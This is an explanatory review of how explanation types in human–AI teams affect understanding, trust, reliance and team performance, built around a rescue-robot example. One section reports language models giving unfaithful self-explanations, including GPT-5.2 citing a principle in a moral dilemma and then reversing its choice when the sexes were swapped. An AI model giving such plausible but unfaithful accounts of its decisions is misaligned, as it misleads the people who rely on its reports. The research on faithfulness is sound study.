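# Explanation Types in Human–AI Teams: Effects on Understanding, Trust and Performance

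## The types of explanation, the roles of the AI and the outcomes measured

A human–AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system working towards a common goal. The AI may be a program that recommends a diagnosis to a doctor, or a robot that searches a burning building alongside a fire crew. The person sees what the system does but little of what produced that behaviour. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft, Verhagen (2026) notes that people make sense of a machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to it, and that without explanations they may attribute the wrong ones. Explainable AI is the field that builds systems able to give information about their own behaviour and studies how that information affects the people who receive it.

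Suppose an earthquake has damaged a building and a rescue robot proposes to its human commander that it search site A before site B. The robot's heat camera shows one person at A, four minutes away along an open corridor, and two people at B, where rubble at the entrance would delay the robot by fifteen minutes. The commander could ask several questions about this proposal, each calling for a different type of explanation.

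| Type | The commander's question | The robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| What | What do you propose? | "I propose to search site A first, then site B." |
| Why | Why A first? | "My heat camera shows a person at site A and I can get there in four minutes." |
| Why-not | Why not B first? | "Rubble at the entrance to site B would delay me by fifteen minutes." |
| What-if | What if the corridor to A collapses? | "If that corridor collapsed, I would search site B first." |
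| How-to | What would make you start with B? | "If your crew cleared the entrance to site B, I would start there." |
| Confidence level | How sure are you? | "I am 80% confident that site A is the right place to start." |
| Example-based | Have you met a case like this? | "In three past searches with similar readings and access, starting at the nearer site was right." |

Most of these names follow a list in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011), which describes a phone application that infers whether someone is free to take a call. Users could choose what, why, why not, how to, what if, and how certain questions from a menu. The menu also offered the inputs behind an inference and the other outputs the application could have given, but it did not include past cases.

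Some of the types are easy to confuse. A why explanation gives the reasons for choosing site A, but some of those reasons may also hold for site B. If there are people at both sites, "there is a person at A" does not explain the choice between them. A why-not explanation, also called contrastive in the literature, has to name a difference between the two sites. In a what-if explanation, the commander supplies a condition and the robot returns the output. A how-to explanation does the reverse, returning the condition that would produce the output she wants. Lim and Dey used "how to" a little more loosely, for a description of when the application would typically reach a given output, regardless of the present case.

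A counterfactual explanation is a version of the case, usually changed as little as possible, that receives a different output. Here it is the same building with a clear entrance to B, where the robot would then start. The commander can read this as a why-not (the rubble kept B from coming first) or as a how-to (clear the rubble). A confidence level is an estimate of how likely a proposal is to be right, without reasons. It is useful only so far as it is accurate, meaning that about 80 of every 100 proposals marked "80%" are right.

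### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen's dissertation divides this list into transparency and explanation. Transparency is disclosing information about the system, such as its goals, knowledge, decisions and actions. Explanation is clarifying what the system has disclosed by giving causes and relating one element to another. "I propose to search site A first" is transparency. Adding the heat reading and the four minutes turns it into an explanation, because the commander now knows which perception led to which decision. With disclosure alone, she can still work out a reason, but it takes more effort and she may get it wrong, for instance by supposing that the robot had found nobody at B.

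By this standard, a "what" explanation is strictly speaking not an explanation, so it is the natural baseline for testing the others. A confidence level is harder to classify because it discloses a number without clarifying how the robot arrived at it. Yet Verhagen lists confidence explanations among the most common types, along with contrastive explanations and those that name the features behind a decision.

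The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs largely for military operations, uses the same words differently. It defines transparency as people being able to understand and predict the system, whereas Verhagen uses the word for something the machine does. The report then divides transparency by time, into a real-time display of what the AI is doing and explainability, which covers the reasoning behind a past action or recommendation. The two schemes often classify a message the same way, but a reason displayed while the robot is moving is an explanation for Verhagen and does not fit neatly into the National Academies' scheme. Verhagen's usage is more practical for reading experiments because it separates the message, which a designer can vary, from the understanding that a researcher has to measure.

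### Adviser, teammate, allocator

An AI adviser recommends and a human decides. Psychologists studied this arrangement between people long before AI. In their judge–adviser framework, a judge receives advice and must choose what to do with it. The commander is in this position when the robot proposes an order of search and waits for her decision. She needs an explanation that helps her decide whether this proposal is right. Reasons help if she can check them against what she knows, and a contrast helps if it compares the robot's choice with the site she would have picked herself.

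An AI teammate acts alongside the commander. Once the robot is inside the building, she has her own work to do, and much of what she needs to know is where it is, what it will do next and when it will need help. Drawing on earlier work on joint activity, Verhagen names three requirements, observability, predictability and directability, which mean that each member must be able to see, anticipate and steer what the other does. How much information this takes depends on how much the two rely on each other. If the robot cannot lift a beam, the commander must know about it or the rescue stops. If the robot can lift the beam but only slowly, help is optional, and a message is worth sending only when her help would save time.

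The most useful type also depends on how much time people have. The National Academies committee believes that people under time pressure will decide mainly from a real-time display, while explanations help them on later occasions by improving their understanding of how the system works. The report also includes a more sceptical view, that people in demanding operations cannot spare the attention to review an AI's performance and should get this information in training beforehand or in a debriefing afterwards.

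An AI allocator decides who does what. The robot might assign itself site A and send the crew to site B, or keep the decision about which of two people to reach first. The commander then needs to know why the robot divided the work this way, what is likely to follow and how she can take a task back. She can reject a bad recommendation because she sees it, but she may never see a decision that the robot has kept for itself. Verhagen ties this to meaningful human control, the requirement that people remain in control of an AI's behaviour and morally responsible for it. A right to override does not meet this requirement if the person holding it does not understand the decision she would be overriding.

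The same AI system can take on all of these roles within an hour, so a type of explanation that helps in one role may be useless or distracting in the next.

### What researchers measure

Understanding is a person's knowledge of how the AI works and why it behaves as it does. Researchers can measure it by asking people how well they think they understand the system. Verhagen used a questionnaire of eight statements, rated on a seven-point scale, about how explainable, understandable and predictable the robot seemed. Researchers can also test people by showing them a new case, asking what the AI will do, and marking the answer. A test is better evidence because a fluent message may leave the commander feeling well informed but still unable to predict the robot's next move. Verhagen also considers objective measures more robust.

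Situation awareness is knowledge of the current state of the task. It includes perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A person can understand how the robot ranks sites without knowing where it is. The standard measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, asks questions about it and compares the answers with its true state at that moment. Verhagen's questions included which areas the robot had searched, where it was and what it was doing, and the score was the percentage of correct answers.

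Workload is the demand that the task places on the person. It is included as an outcome because people have to read the explanations, often while doing something else. Studies in this literature most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Verhagen used the unweighted average of the six ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

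Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the AI. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The scale in Verhagen's work has eight items, rated from one to five, including confidence in the robot, its reliability and safety, wariness of it and how much the person likes working with it. Trust should match how trustworthy the AI really is, so more trust is not always better, and researchers cannot tell from a trust score alone whether the two match.

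Reliance describes whether a person follows or overrides the AI's output. It does not always match trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a commander with four sites and no spare crew may follow a robot she distrusts.

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions in which the person's answer matches the AI's. It overstates reliance, since the person may have chosen the same answer without the AI. Many experiments therefore have people decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Reliance on a teammate needs other measures,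 because there may be no advice to accept. Verhagen took the victims that the participant had found first and measured the share that the participant left for the robot to rescue.

Neither fraction takes account of whether the AI was right. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is overriding it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure these things, found two main approaches in about equal use. One looks only at the final decision and counts errors of each kind. The other looks only at cases of initial disagreement in which either the person or the AI was right, and calculates two ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out the formulas:

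- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

If the commander's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct in 20 cases, and she switched to the AI's answer in 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 0.6. If her first answer was right and the advice was wrong in 10 cases, and she kept her answer in 7 of them, her relative self-reliance is 0.7. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Measuring reliance this precisely requires everyone to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which is not how people use most systems.

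All of these ratios also require a definite piece of advice that is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the ratios don't work for large language models, whose users converse over many turns, keep part of an answer and discard the rest, and often ask questions with no correct answer.

### Complementary performance

The last outcome is team performance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call performance complementary when the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Suppose the commander alone picks the right site 70% of the time and the robot alone 75%. If they reach 74% together, the robot has improved her accuracy by four percentage points, but it would have done better choosing alone. If they reach 78%, their performance is complementary.

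As a formula:

complementarity effect = team score − the higher of the human's score and the AI's score

This gives 74 − 75 = −1 in one case and 78 − 75 = +3 in the other. A team at exactly 75% does not qualify. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for beating the human alone and "human–AI synergy" for beating both the human alone and the AI alone. A claim that an AI improved performance can refer to either standard, so it is useful to check which one a paper means.

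How large a positive effect can be depends on how often the commander is right when the robot is wrong, which happens in 25 of every 100 cases. If she were wrong in all 25 too, choosing between their answers could give at most 75% accuracy. If she were right in all 25, always choosing the correct answer would give 100%.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes how group averages can also mislead. Suppose two commanders score 60% and 80% alone, again an average of 70%. The weaker one copies the robot and gets 75%, while the stronger one ignores it and stays at 80%. Their average is now 77.5%, above both the human average and the robot's score, although neither commander has beaten the higher of her own solo score and the robot's.

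### How a why explanation can raise trust and lower accuracy

The example of the same commander, with invented figures, shows how the outcomes can diverge. Over 100 choices between two sites, the robot is right 75 times. At first it sends only "what" messages. She follows 69 of its 75 correct proposals and 16 of its 25 wrong ones. She overrides the other 9 wrong proposals, so she is right 69 + 9 = 78 times.

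Now the robot adds a reason to its proposal, saying that the heat camera shows a person at site A. This is the robot's actual reason, but in some of the cases the warm object is a boiler. She used to check the floor plan, where the boiler is marked, when she had only the proposal, but she stops checking once she is given a sensible reason. She follows 72 of the correct proposals and 23 of the wrong ones, and is right 72 + 2 = 74 times. Her trust score rises, say from 3.4 to 4.0 out of five, so a researcher who had collected only the questionnaires would report an improvement. However, underreliance has fallen by 3 cases while overreliance has risen by 7, and the team is no longer complementary.

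The result also depends on how often the robot is right. The why message has made her 4 percentage points more likely to follow a correct proposal and 28 points more likely to follow a wrong one. At those rates, the message lowers her accuracy if the robot is right less than 87.5% of the time and raises it if the robot is right more often. With a robot that was right 95% of the time, the same changes in her behavior would raise her accuracy from about 89% to about 92%, still below the 95% the robot would achieve alone.

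## How each type is derived from a model, and what theory predicts

The heat reading in the last example was the robot's actual reason for choosing site A. Not every system can report its actual reason, and how close it comes depends on how it reaches its decisions. The easiest case is a formula short enough to work out by hand. Suppose that in another building the rescue robot scores each site as follows and goes first to the site with the higher score:

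score = 4 × expected victims − 2 × hazard − distance

Site A has 3 expected victims, a hazard rating of 2 and a distance of 1. Site B has 2 expected victims, no hazard and a distance of 2.

| Points from | Expected victims | Hazard | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | +12 | −4 | −1 | 7 |
| Site B | +8 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| A minus B | +4 | −4 | +1 | 1 |

The "what" message is that the robot proposes site A. The "why" explanation is the row for A, where the expected victims add 12 points, the hazard subtracts 4 and the distance subtracts 1. The "why-not" explanation for B is the bottom row.

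Both explanations are exact, but they would lead the commander to different conclusions. She would conclude from the row for A that victims matter most and distance hardly matters. The bottom row shows that A's extra victim and extra hazard cancel out, so A is ahead only because it is nearer. If she knows a shortcut to B, only the why-not explanation shows her that the shortcut could change the decision.

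For a what-if explanation, the robot runs the formula again with the new condition. If the hazard at A rises to 3, A scores 12 − 6 − 1 = 5 and B wins. A how-to explanation works backwards from the margin. A leads by 1 point and loses 2 points for each unit of hazard, so B wins once the hazard at A rises by more than 0.5. The commander would not make A more dangerous to change the robot's choice, but she can use this threshold to check its estimate of the hazard. If she thinks the true hazard is closer to 3 than to 2, she has grounds to override. To give her a how-to answer she can act on, the robot would have to consider only things she can change, such as the route to B.

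A common way to get a confidence level is the softmax function, which turns scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

confidence in A = e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁶) ≈ 0.73

The 0.73 confidence depends only on the one-point margin, whose size is partly arbitrary. Doubling all the weights in the formula would leave every choice unchanged but raise the confidence to 0.88. The designer therefore has to check the confidence values against past outcomes and rescale them if they are inaccurate. Even then, the robot would report the same confidence whether its camera's view was clear or obscured by smoke, because the formula treats the estimates as known. The National Academies report lists uncertainty in the data separately from uncertainty in how the system interprets them, in its projections and in whether the chosen action will work.

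For an example-based explanation, the robot looks up the past missions with the most similar figures. It might find two that are equally similar to the present case and differ from it only in the hazard at A. In one, the hazard was 1 and the robot chose A; in the other, it was 3 and the robot chose B. The first makes the proposal look well supported, while the second shows that a small change in the hazard could have reversed it. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a position paper that matches explanation types to people's reasons for asking, includes counter-examples like the second among the cases a system can show. The robot used neither mission in its calculation. The examples would be the actual reason for a choice only in a system that decides by looking up similar cases.

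### Finding the smallest change

The how-to answer above changed only one number, and the general problem is to search over all of them. Let x be the present input, f the model and y′ the output someone wants. A counterfactual x′ solves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d measures how far the changed case is from the real one, and the answer depends heavily on it. B also wins if the expected victims at A fall by just over 0.25, which is a smaller number than 0.5, but victims and hazard are in different units. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, measured by its median absolute deviation (MAD), and adding up the results:

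d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the MAD is 2 for hazard and 0.5 for expected victims, the scaled change is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 for hazard and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for expected victims, so the hazard change is smaller. This measure also tends to favour changing only a few features, which shortens the message.

To search for x′, they combine the two requirements in one expression:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

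The squared term penalizes distance from the target output, and d penalizes distance from the real case. The program solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

A single counterfactual shows only some of the factors a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, but none for white students did, even though the same network scored both groups. Someone who saw only a white student's counterfactual could wrongly conclude that race played no role. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose offering several different counterfactuals.

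What-if answers and counterfactuals also describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) points out that f may not account for causal relationships in the data. A fire that raised the hazard at A might also block the corridor and lengthen the route, but a calculation with the robot's formula changes the hazard and leaves the distance at 1.

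### The Intelligibility Toolkit

Lim and Dey built the Intelligibility Toolkit, which generates such explanations automatically. Their phone application used it to produce the eight types on its menu from three common kinds of decision model. Written rules determined whether someone was available, a decision tree recognised how the person was moving, and a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from several features, recognised sounds.

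The form of the answer to the same question depends on the model. For the rules, a why explanation lists the conditions that led to the result. For the decision tree, a why-not explanation gives thresholds. For example, the application did not infer cycling because, among other things, the phone's movement was below the tree's threshold for cycling. For the sound classifier, the explanation is a bar chart of evidence for and against a result, similar to the bottom row of the robot's table. The chart might show that most features point to music and only the fluctuation in pitch points to talking.

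How-to explanations were harder to get from the classifiers. For motion and sound, the application showed only the average input values for the desired result. Lim and colleagues later noted that weights of evidence are also of little use for how-to explanations. The robot's formula is an exception, because dividing the margin by a weight gives the change required.

The raw output was also too technical for ordinary users. Lim and Dey renamed "spectral entropy" "pitch pureness", left out some sound features and shortened the lists of reasons, accepting that the explanations would be less complete. They offered what-if questions only about availability, since users could not meaningfully change the frequencies in a sound. So even when a model is simple enough to explain exactly, users may see an edited explanation.

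### What becomes approximate in a neural network

A neural network has no short list of terms to read off. Even the small grade-prediction network had 941 weights. The what-if explanation remains exact, because the program only has to run the network on the new input. The why explanation is harder to derive, because the effect of hazard in a network may depend on the number of victims and the distance, so there may be no fixed contributions to add up.

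Many methods deal with this by fitting a simple formula that imitates the network near the present case. Wachter and colleagues object that such a formula may be arbitrarily bad for other inputs, and that a designer has to trade its accuracy against its simplicity and the range of cases it covers. They found that these formulas could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even for a model with only one variable. A why-not explanation calculated from such estimates has the same weakness.

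Counterfactuals are more reliable, because anyone can run the changed case through the network and confirm that the output changes. The change may not be the smallest possible, though, because the search adjusts the input step by step and can stop at a solution that is only better than others close to it. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result, but *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found one dataset that remained difficult for their method even after tuning. The method also needs a model with usable gradients, which let the program calculate how a slight change in the input would shift the output. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes an alternative that translates the problem into logical constraints for a solver. This works with any model and can rule out implausible cases.

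Plausibility matters because the smallest change that alters a model's output may be meaningless to a person. In image recognition, changes too slight to see can make a model label a picture completely differently. The altered picture meets the mathematical definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing to the person looking at it.

### When a language model writes the explanation

When a language model puts another system's figures into words, a designer can check the text against those figures. For example, "I chose A because more people are there and it is nearer" is true, but it leaves out the hazard that cancelled out the extra victim's weight in the decision.

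A language model's reasons are much harder to check when the model also made the decision, because there is no table to compare them with. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. A language model can therefore write a fluent, good justification that is not faithful.

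Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by prediction. A language model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted what it would answer in a similar case with at most two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

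normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 0.2. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about how it decides.

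Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

These results are encouraging for short decisions based on a list of facts, but the predictors were language models, and people may learn less from the same text or believe more of it. The measure also shows whether an explanation helps to predict the model's behaviour, which is not quite the same as whether it describes the model's computation. A more basic problem, raised in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that models making the same predictions use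 the same reasoning. Yet a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. Training may help, though *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns users against unwarranted trust even in models trained this way.

### Miller's contrastive account

Miller argues that people ask why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil). They rarely want the complete cause of an event and instead expect one or two relevant causes. He also argues that they find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause accompanies them.

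This should make the designer's job easier, since an explanation only has to cover the differences. Miller criticises systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations. The robot would be doing this if it gave the commander the rows for both sites and left her to work out the differences.

People often leave the foil out, so "Why A?" might mean "rather than B" or "rather than waiting for the crew". Reading it as "rather than not A" doesn't help, because a full answer would then need every cause of the choice. Researchers also disagree about whether every why question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that some don't. They say people ask these out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

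Miller's account implies a prediction about team performance, though he does not make it himself. If the commander expected B, a why-not explanation about B should help her judge the proposal more than a list of everything that counted for A would, because it is shorter and identifies a difference she can check. If she expected A as well, the why-not explanation should help little. Lim, Dey and Avrahami's experiment, in the next section, compares the two types directly.

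The prediction for trust is weaker. A contrastive explanation can improve understanding, and people may trust what they understand. But Miller points out that the explainer may want to persuade while the listener wants to understand, so a convincing explanation can win trust without being true.

The account would be in doubt if people who had expected B were no better at judging the robot's choices after a contrast with B than after the full list of reasons for A. A failed experiment would be only weak evidence against it if the designer had guessed the wrong foil. A finding that confidence levels improve decisions would also be weak evidence, because Miller claims that probabilities make poor explanations, not that they are useless as advice.

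### The agent transparency model

Miller starts from a person asking a question. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, start from an operator who has to supervise a machine while a mission is under way. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model divides what the operator needs to know into three levels:

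- Level 1: the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2: its reasoning and the constraints it is working under.
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

Level 1 corresponds to "what" messages and level 2 to "why" explanations. Level 3 includes confidence levels. It also includes projections, but these concern the agent's actual plan, while a what-if explanation concerns a condition that the operator supplies. The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness, but a display need not include all of them, whereas a person has to perceive a situation before understanding it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

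The model predicts that operators who know what the agent is doing and how reliable it is will trust it to the right degree and rely on it appropriately, which should improve performance. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that more information should lower trust in an agent the operator can see is unreliable, so the model does not predict a general rise in trust. They also expect workload to increase with the amount of information, although the agent can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

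In tasks with more than two options, an operator may correctly reject a bad plan but replace it with another bad one. Their scheme counts this as an error, whereas simply counting overrides of wrong advice would record it as a success.

A fair test would vary the agent's reliability. The results would count against the model if showing operators all three levels, instead of only level 1, raised their trust in poor agents as well as good ones, or did not reduce the number of wrong proposals they accepted.

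Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested the levels separately. In their online game, 180 people defended cities from missiles, in some sessions with help from an aiming agent that was right 80% of the time. Each person saw one of six displays, two for each level. They concluded that level 1 displays improved performance and level 2 displays increased trust.

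In sessions with a display but no aiming agent, numbering the missiles by priority raised the share of hits that were on real threats by 5 percentage points compared with playing without help, while marking threats with coloured shapes lowered it by 1 point. Both were level 1 displays, so the level alone cannot explain the difference. Self-rated situation awareness did not differ significantly between displays, and the paper's results and discussion sections give opposite findings for one comparison of trust. The experiment is weak evidence either way, and it also cannot show whether the levels work better together, because each person saw only one.

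### Mental-model theory

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Miller traces the idea to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to form a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. The effect of an explanation should therefore extend beyond the decision it explains.

The commander may be wrong about the robot's formula. Suppose she believes that it subtracts 3 points for each unit of hazard instead of 2. By her calculation, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so the choice of A surprises her. Telling her that the weight is 2 removes the surprise and corrects her expectations for later missions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls this model reconciliation. The system works out what the person believes about it and supplies the relevant correction. The foil here is the plan the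 person would expect from those beliefs.

In theory, different types of explanation also serve different purposes. Lim and colleagues link confidence levels and examples to learning how a system behaves in general, and how-to and what-if explanations to predicting and controlling it. They know of no explanation based on feature contributions that helps with prediction and control. That claim seems too strong for the robot's formula, since someone who sees the inputs and contributions can work out the weights and predict every choice. It is more convincing for a neural network, whose contributions may change from one case to the next.

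The theory predicts that trust will match the AI's reliability more closely from case to case. Once the commander knows that the robot relies on heat, she should trust it less in buildings with boilers. The National Academies report, drawing on work by Lee and See, says that people may also trust a system without such understanding, because it makes them feel safe or because it talks like an expert in their field. It warns that explanations can lead to overreliance even when they contain no meaningful new information.

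The theory predicts that explanations will improve performance more as people gain experience, and that the benefit will last after the explanations stop, provided the AI stays the same. If the system keeps learning, the person's mental model of it will go out of date. To test the theory, a researcher could show one group the robot's proposals with explanations for fifty missions and another group only the proposals, then switch the explanations off and ask both groups to predict the robot's next choices. If the first group did no better, the explanations had not improved their mental models, and any extra trust they reported must have come from something else.

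## Surveys and comprehension tests: what people ask and what they understand

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran an experiment close to the test of mental-model theory just described. They showed over 200 people examples of a system at work and then tested how well these people understood it. The system was a simple decision tree that took a few sensor readings and gave one of two outputs. Different groups saw automatically generated why, why-not, how-to or what-if explanations, or no explanation.

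In the test, participants filled in missing values, such as the output for a new set of readings, which showed whether they could predict the system. They also gave reasons for its behaviour, which showed whether they knew how it worked. People who had seen "why" explanations understood the system better and reported stronger trust. Those who had seen "why-not" explanations understood it less well but performed adequately. They could predict the system reasonably well but could not explain it well.

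The title attributes an improvement only to these two types. What-if and how-to explanations, which Lim and colleagues later linked to predicting and controlling a system, did not stand out even on a test that required predictions.

### Why the contrast taught less

On Miller's contrastive account, the why-not group should have done best. A likely reason it didn't is that a contrast leaves out part of the rule. Suppose the rescue robot first checks a room's temperature. If the room is hotter than 60°C, the robot stays out. If the room is cooler, the robot checks the floor and enters only if the floor is sound. It comes to a room at 50°C with a cracked floor and stays out.

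The why explanation follows the robot's path through the tree: the room is below 60°C, but the floor is cracked. The why-not explanation mentions only the cracked floor, since the temperature was no obstacle to entering. The shorter explanation is better for a commander deciding about this room. But if a researcher then asks her what the robot will do in a room at 70°C with a sound floor, she is better placed to answer if she read the longer one, because it mentioned the 60°C limit. The brief explanations Miller recommends therefore put people at a disadvantage when a test covers the whole rule.

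The participants in the 2009 experiment also had no particular reason to expect the other output, unlike the surprised questioner in Miller's account. The system had only two outputs, so the program could always identify which alternative to address, but participants often had not asked about it. The result is good evidence against using why-not explanations alone to teach people how a system works, but it provides little evidence about whether they help a surprised person judge a single decision.

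The advantage of why explanations may also depend on the size of the system. For a small decision tree, a why explanation is the path to the decision, which is short and complete. For a neural network, it is usually an estimate of which inputs mattered most, so it leaves things out as well.

### Technique and visual form

Sixteen years later, *Impact of Explanation Techniques and Representations on Users' Comprehension and Confidence in Explainable AI* (Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues, 2025) compared three techniques that designers now use for such models. These were feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the result, like the points in the robot's table; rules, which state the conditions under which the model gives its output; and counterfactuals. The researchers presented these as text or graphics in two domains. The technique mainly affected how well people understood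 the model, while the graphical form affected how confident they were.

A chart can make people more confident in their answers without making the answers better. This is a problem for designers, who often choose between text and a chart by asking users which they like. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from Szymanski and colleagues, whose lay participants preferred visual explanations but performed better with textual ones.

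Schmude and colleagues describe an experiment in which revealing a model's inner workings improved people's test scores but could overwhelm them and lower their own ratings of how well they understood it. Later researchers found the opposite effect with similar explanations. The difference has been attributed to the subject, which was university admissions in one case and finance in the other. That is plausible but hard to check with only two experiments.

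Few recent studies test how-to and what-if explanations as separate types. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested counterfactuals instead, which are only a partial substitute because they show the person one changed case chosen by the program. To test a how-to explanation properly, a researcher would have to ask people to produce a given output and check whether they can. A what-if explanation depends on the person's own questions, so a test would have to record both which conditions people tried and what they learned from the answers. Someone who asks the robot only about small changes in distance will not learn how it treats hazard. This dependence on the person's questions makes what-if explanations harder to test than the other types, which may partly explain the shortage of studies.

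### What people ask for

People don't necessarily want the explanation that teaches them most. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey studied what people want to know, using scenarios from four real-world applications that act on what their sensors detect. In one experiment, they collected the questions people had about these applications and the circumstances in which they had them. In another, they offered people particular types of information, asked which they would want, and checked whether receiving them was satisfying. Demand depended on the situation as well as the application, and people wanted to know more when more was at stake.

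People's preferences also depend on the outcome of the decision. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a study of loan decisions, reports that people preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual when the decision was positive. This makes sense, since an applicant who got the loan has little use for knowing what would have changed the decision. When the decision was negative, there was no significant difference between the formats, even though a refused applicant could use that information.

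These are stated preferences, and some are far removed from actual use. In another part of the same research, respondents judged what a hypothetical consumer would want. Schmude and colleagues came closer to measuring real demand by putting explanations on a table and recording which ones people asked for.

They examined an algorithm developed for the Austrian public employment agency to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. It was a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features such as age, education and nationality and converts the total into a probability. The agency intended the scores as recommendations to counsellors, who could overrule them if they gave a reason. It never put the system into live use, and privacy objections put the project on hold in 2021.

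Schmude and colleagues wrote 36 questions and answers about a system that counsellors use with job-seekers, each on its own sheet. The sheets covered the data, the details of the system, its use by counsellors and its context, meaning who had commissioned it and why. Participants received four basic sheets and could request the rest, at up to three levels of detail. They asked most often for the sheets on context, including the political background and whether job-seekers could contest a decision. Many also regarded the features and their weights as central, and one called them "the basis of the whole system".

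None of the seven explanation types in this report quite covers the questions about context. A why explanation shows a job-seeker which features lowered her score, but not why the agency wants to score her at all. People who may be subject to a system care about why it is used at least as much as about its weights.

### Reading an explanation together

Schmude and colleagues gave the same 36 sheets to 43 people, 12 working alone and the rest in 8 focus groups of three to five. The participants included job counsellors, job-seekers and members of the public, and none had technical knowledge of machine learning. Everyone received the case of a fictional job-seeker, Harald, and had to answer four questions: whether he could change his data, which band of employment chances the system would put him in, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal.

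People working alone answered just over three of the four questions correctly on average, compared with just over two for people in groups. They requested at least as many sheets as the groups and often read a whole category in one go. They also often calculated Harald's exact score, while the groups only estimated it.

The groups' trouble with the score came partly from the explanations. The basic sheet, which was supposed to make the system easier to understand, showed the weights only roughly, as pluses and minuses, while a more detailed sheet gave the exact figures. In one group, a participant who had both sheets asked why the general weighting differed from the exact calculation, and nobody could tell her.

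Social dynamics also mattered. In groups that worked well, people read questions aloud, corrected each other and handed the arithmetic to whoever was good at it. One group of five from the job-training field answered all four questions correctly. In the two groups of job-seekers, the people the algorithm would have scored, some participants gave up. One said she was "too stupid for that", and another said that everything had already been said.

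Differences in education and time weaken the comparison between groups and individuals. Eleven of the 12 people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. Those working alone also had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15 and spent another 10 on a joint decision. Education can't fully explain the groups' worse results, because a group of university graduates also failed to work out the score. But with so few people and no random assignment, the study is better evidence of how groups go wrong than of how much worse they do.

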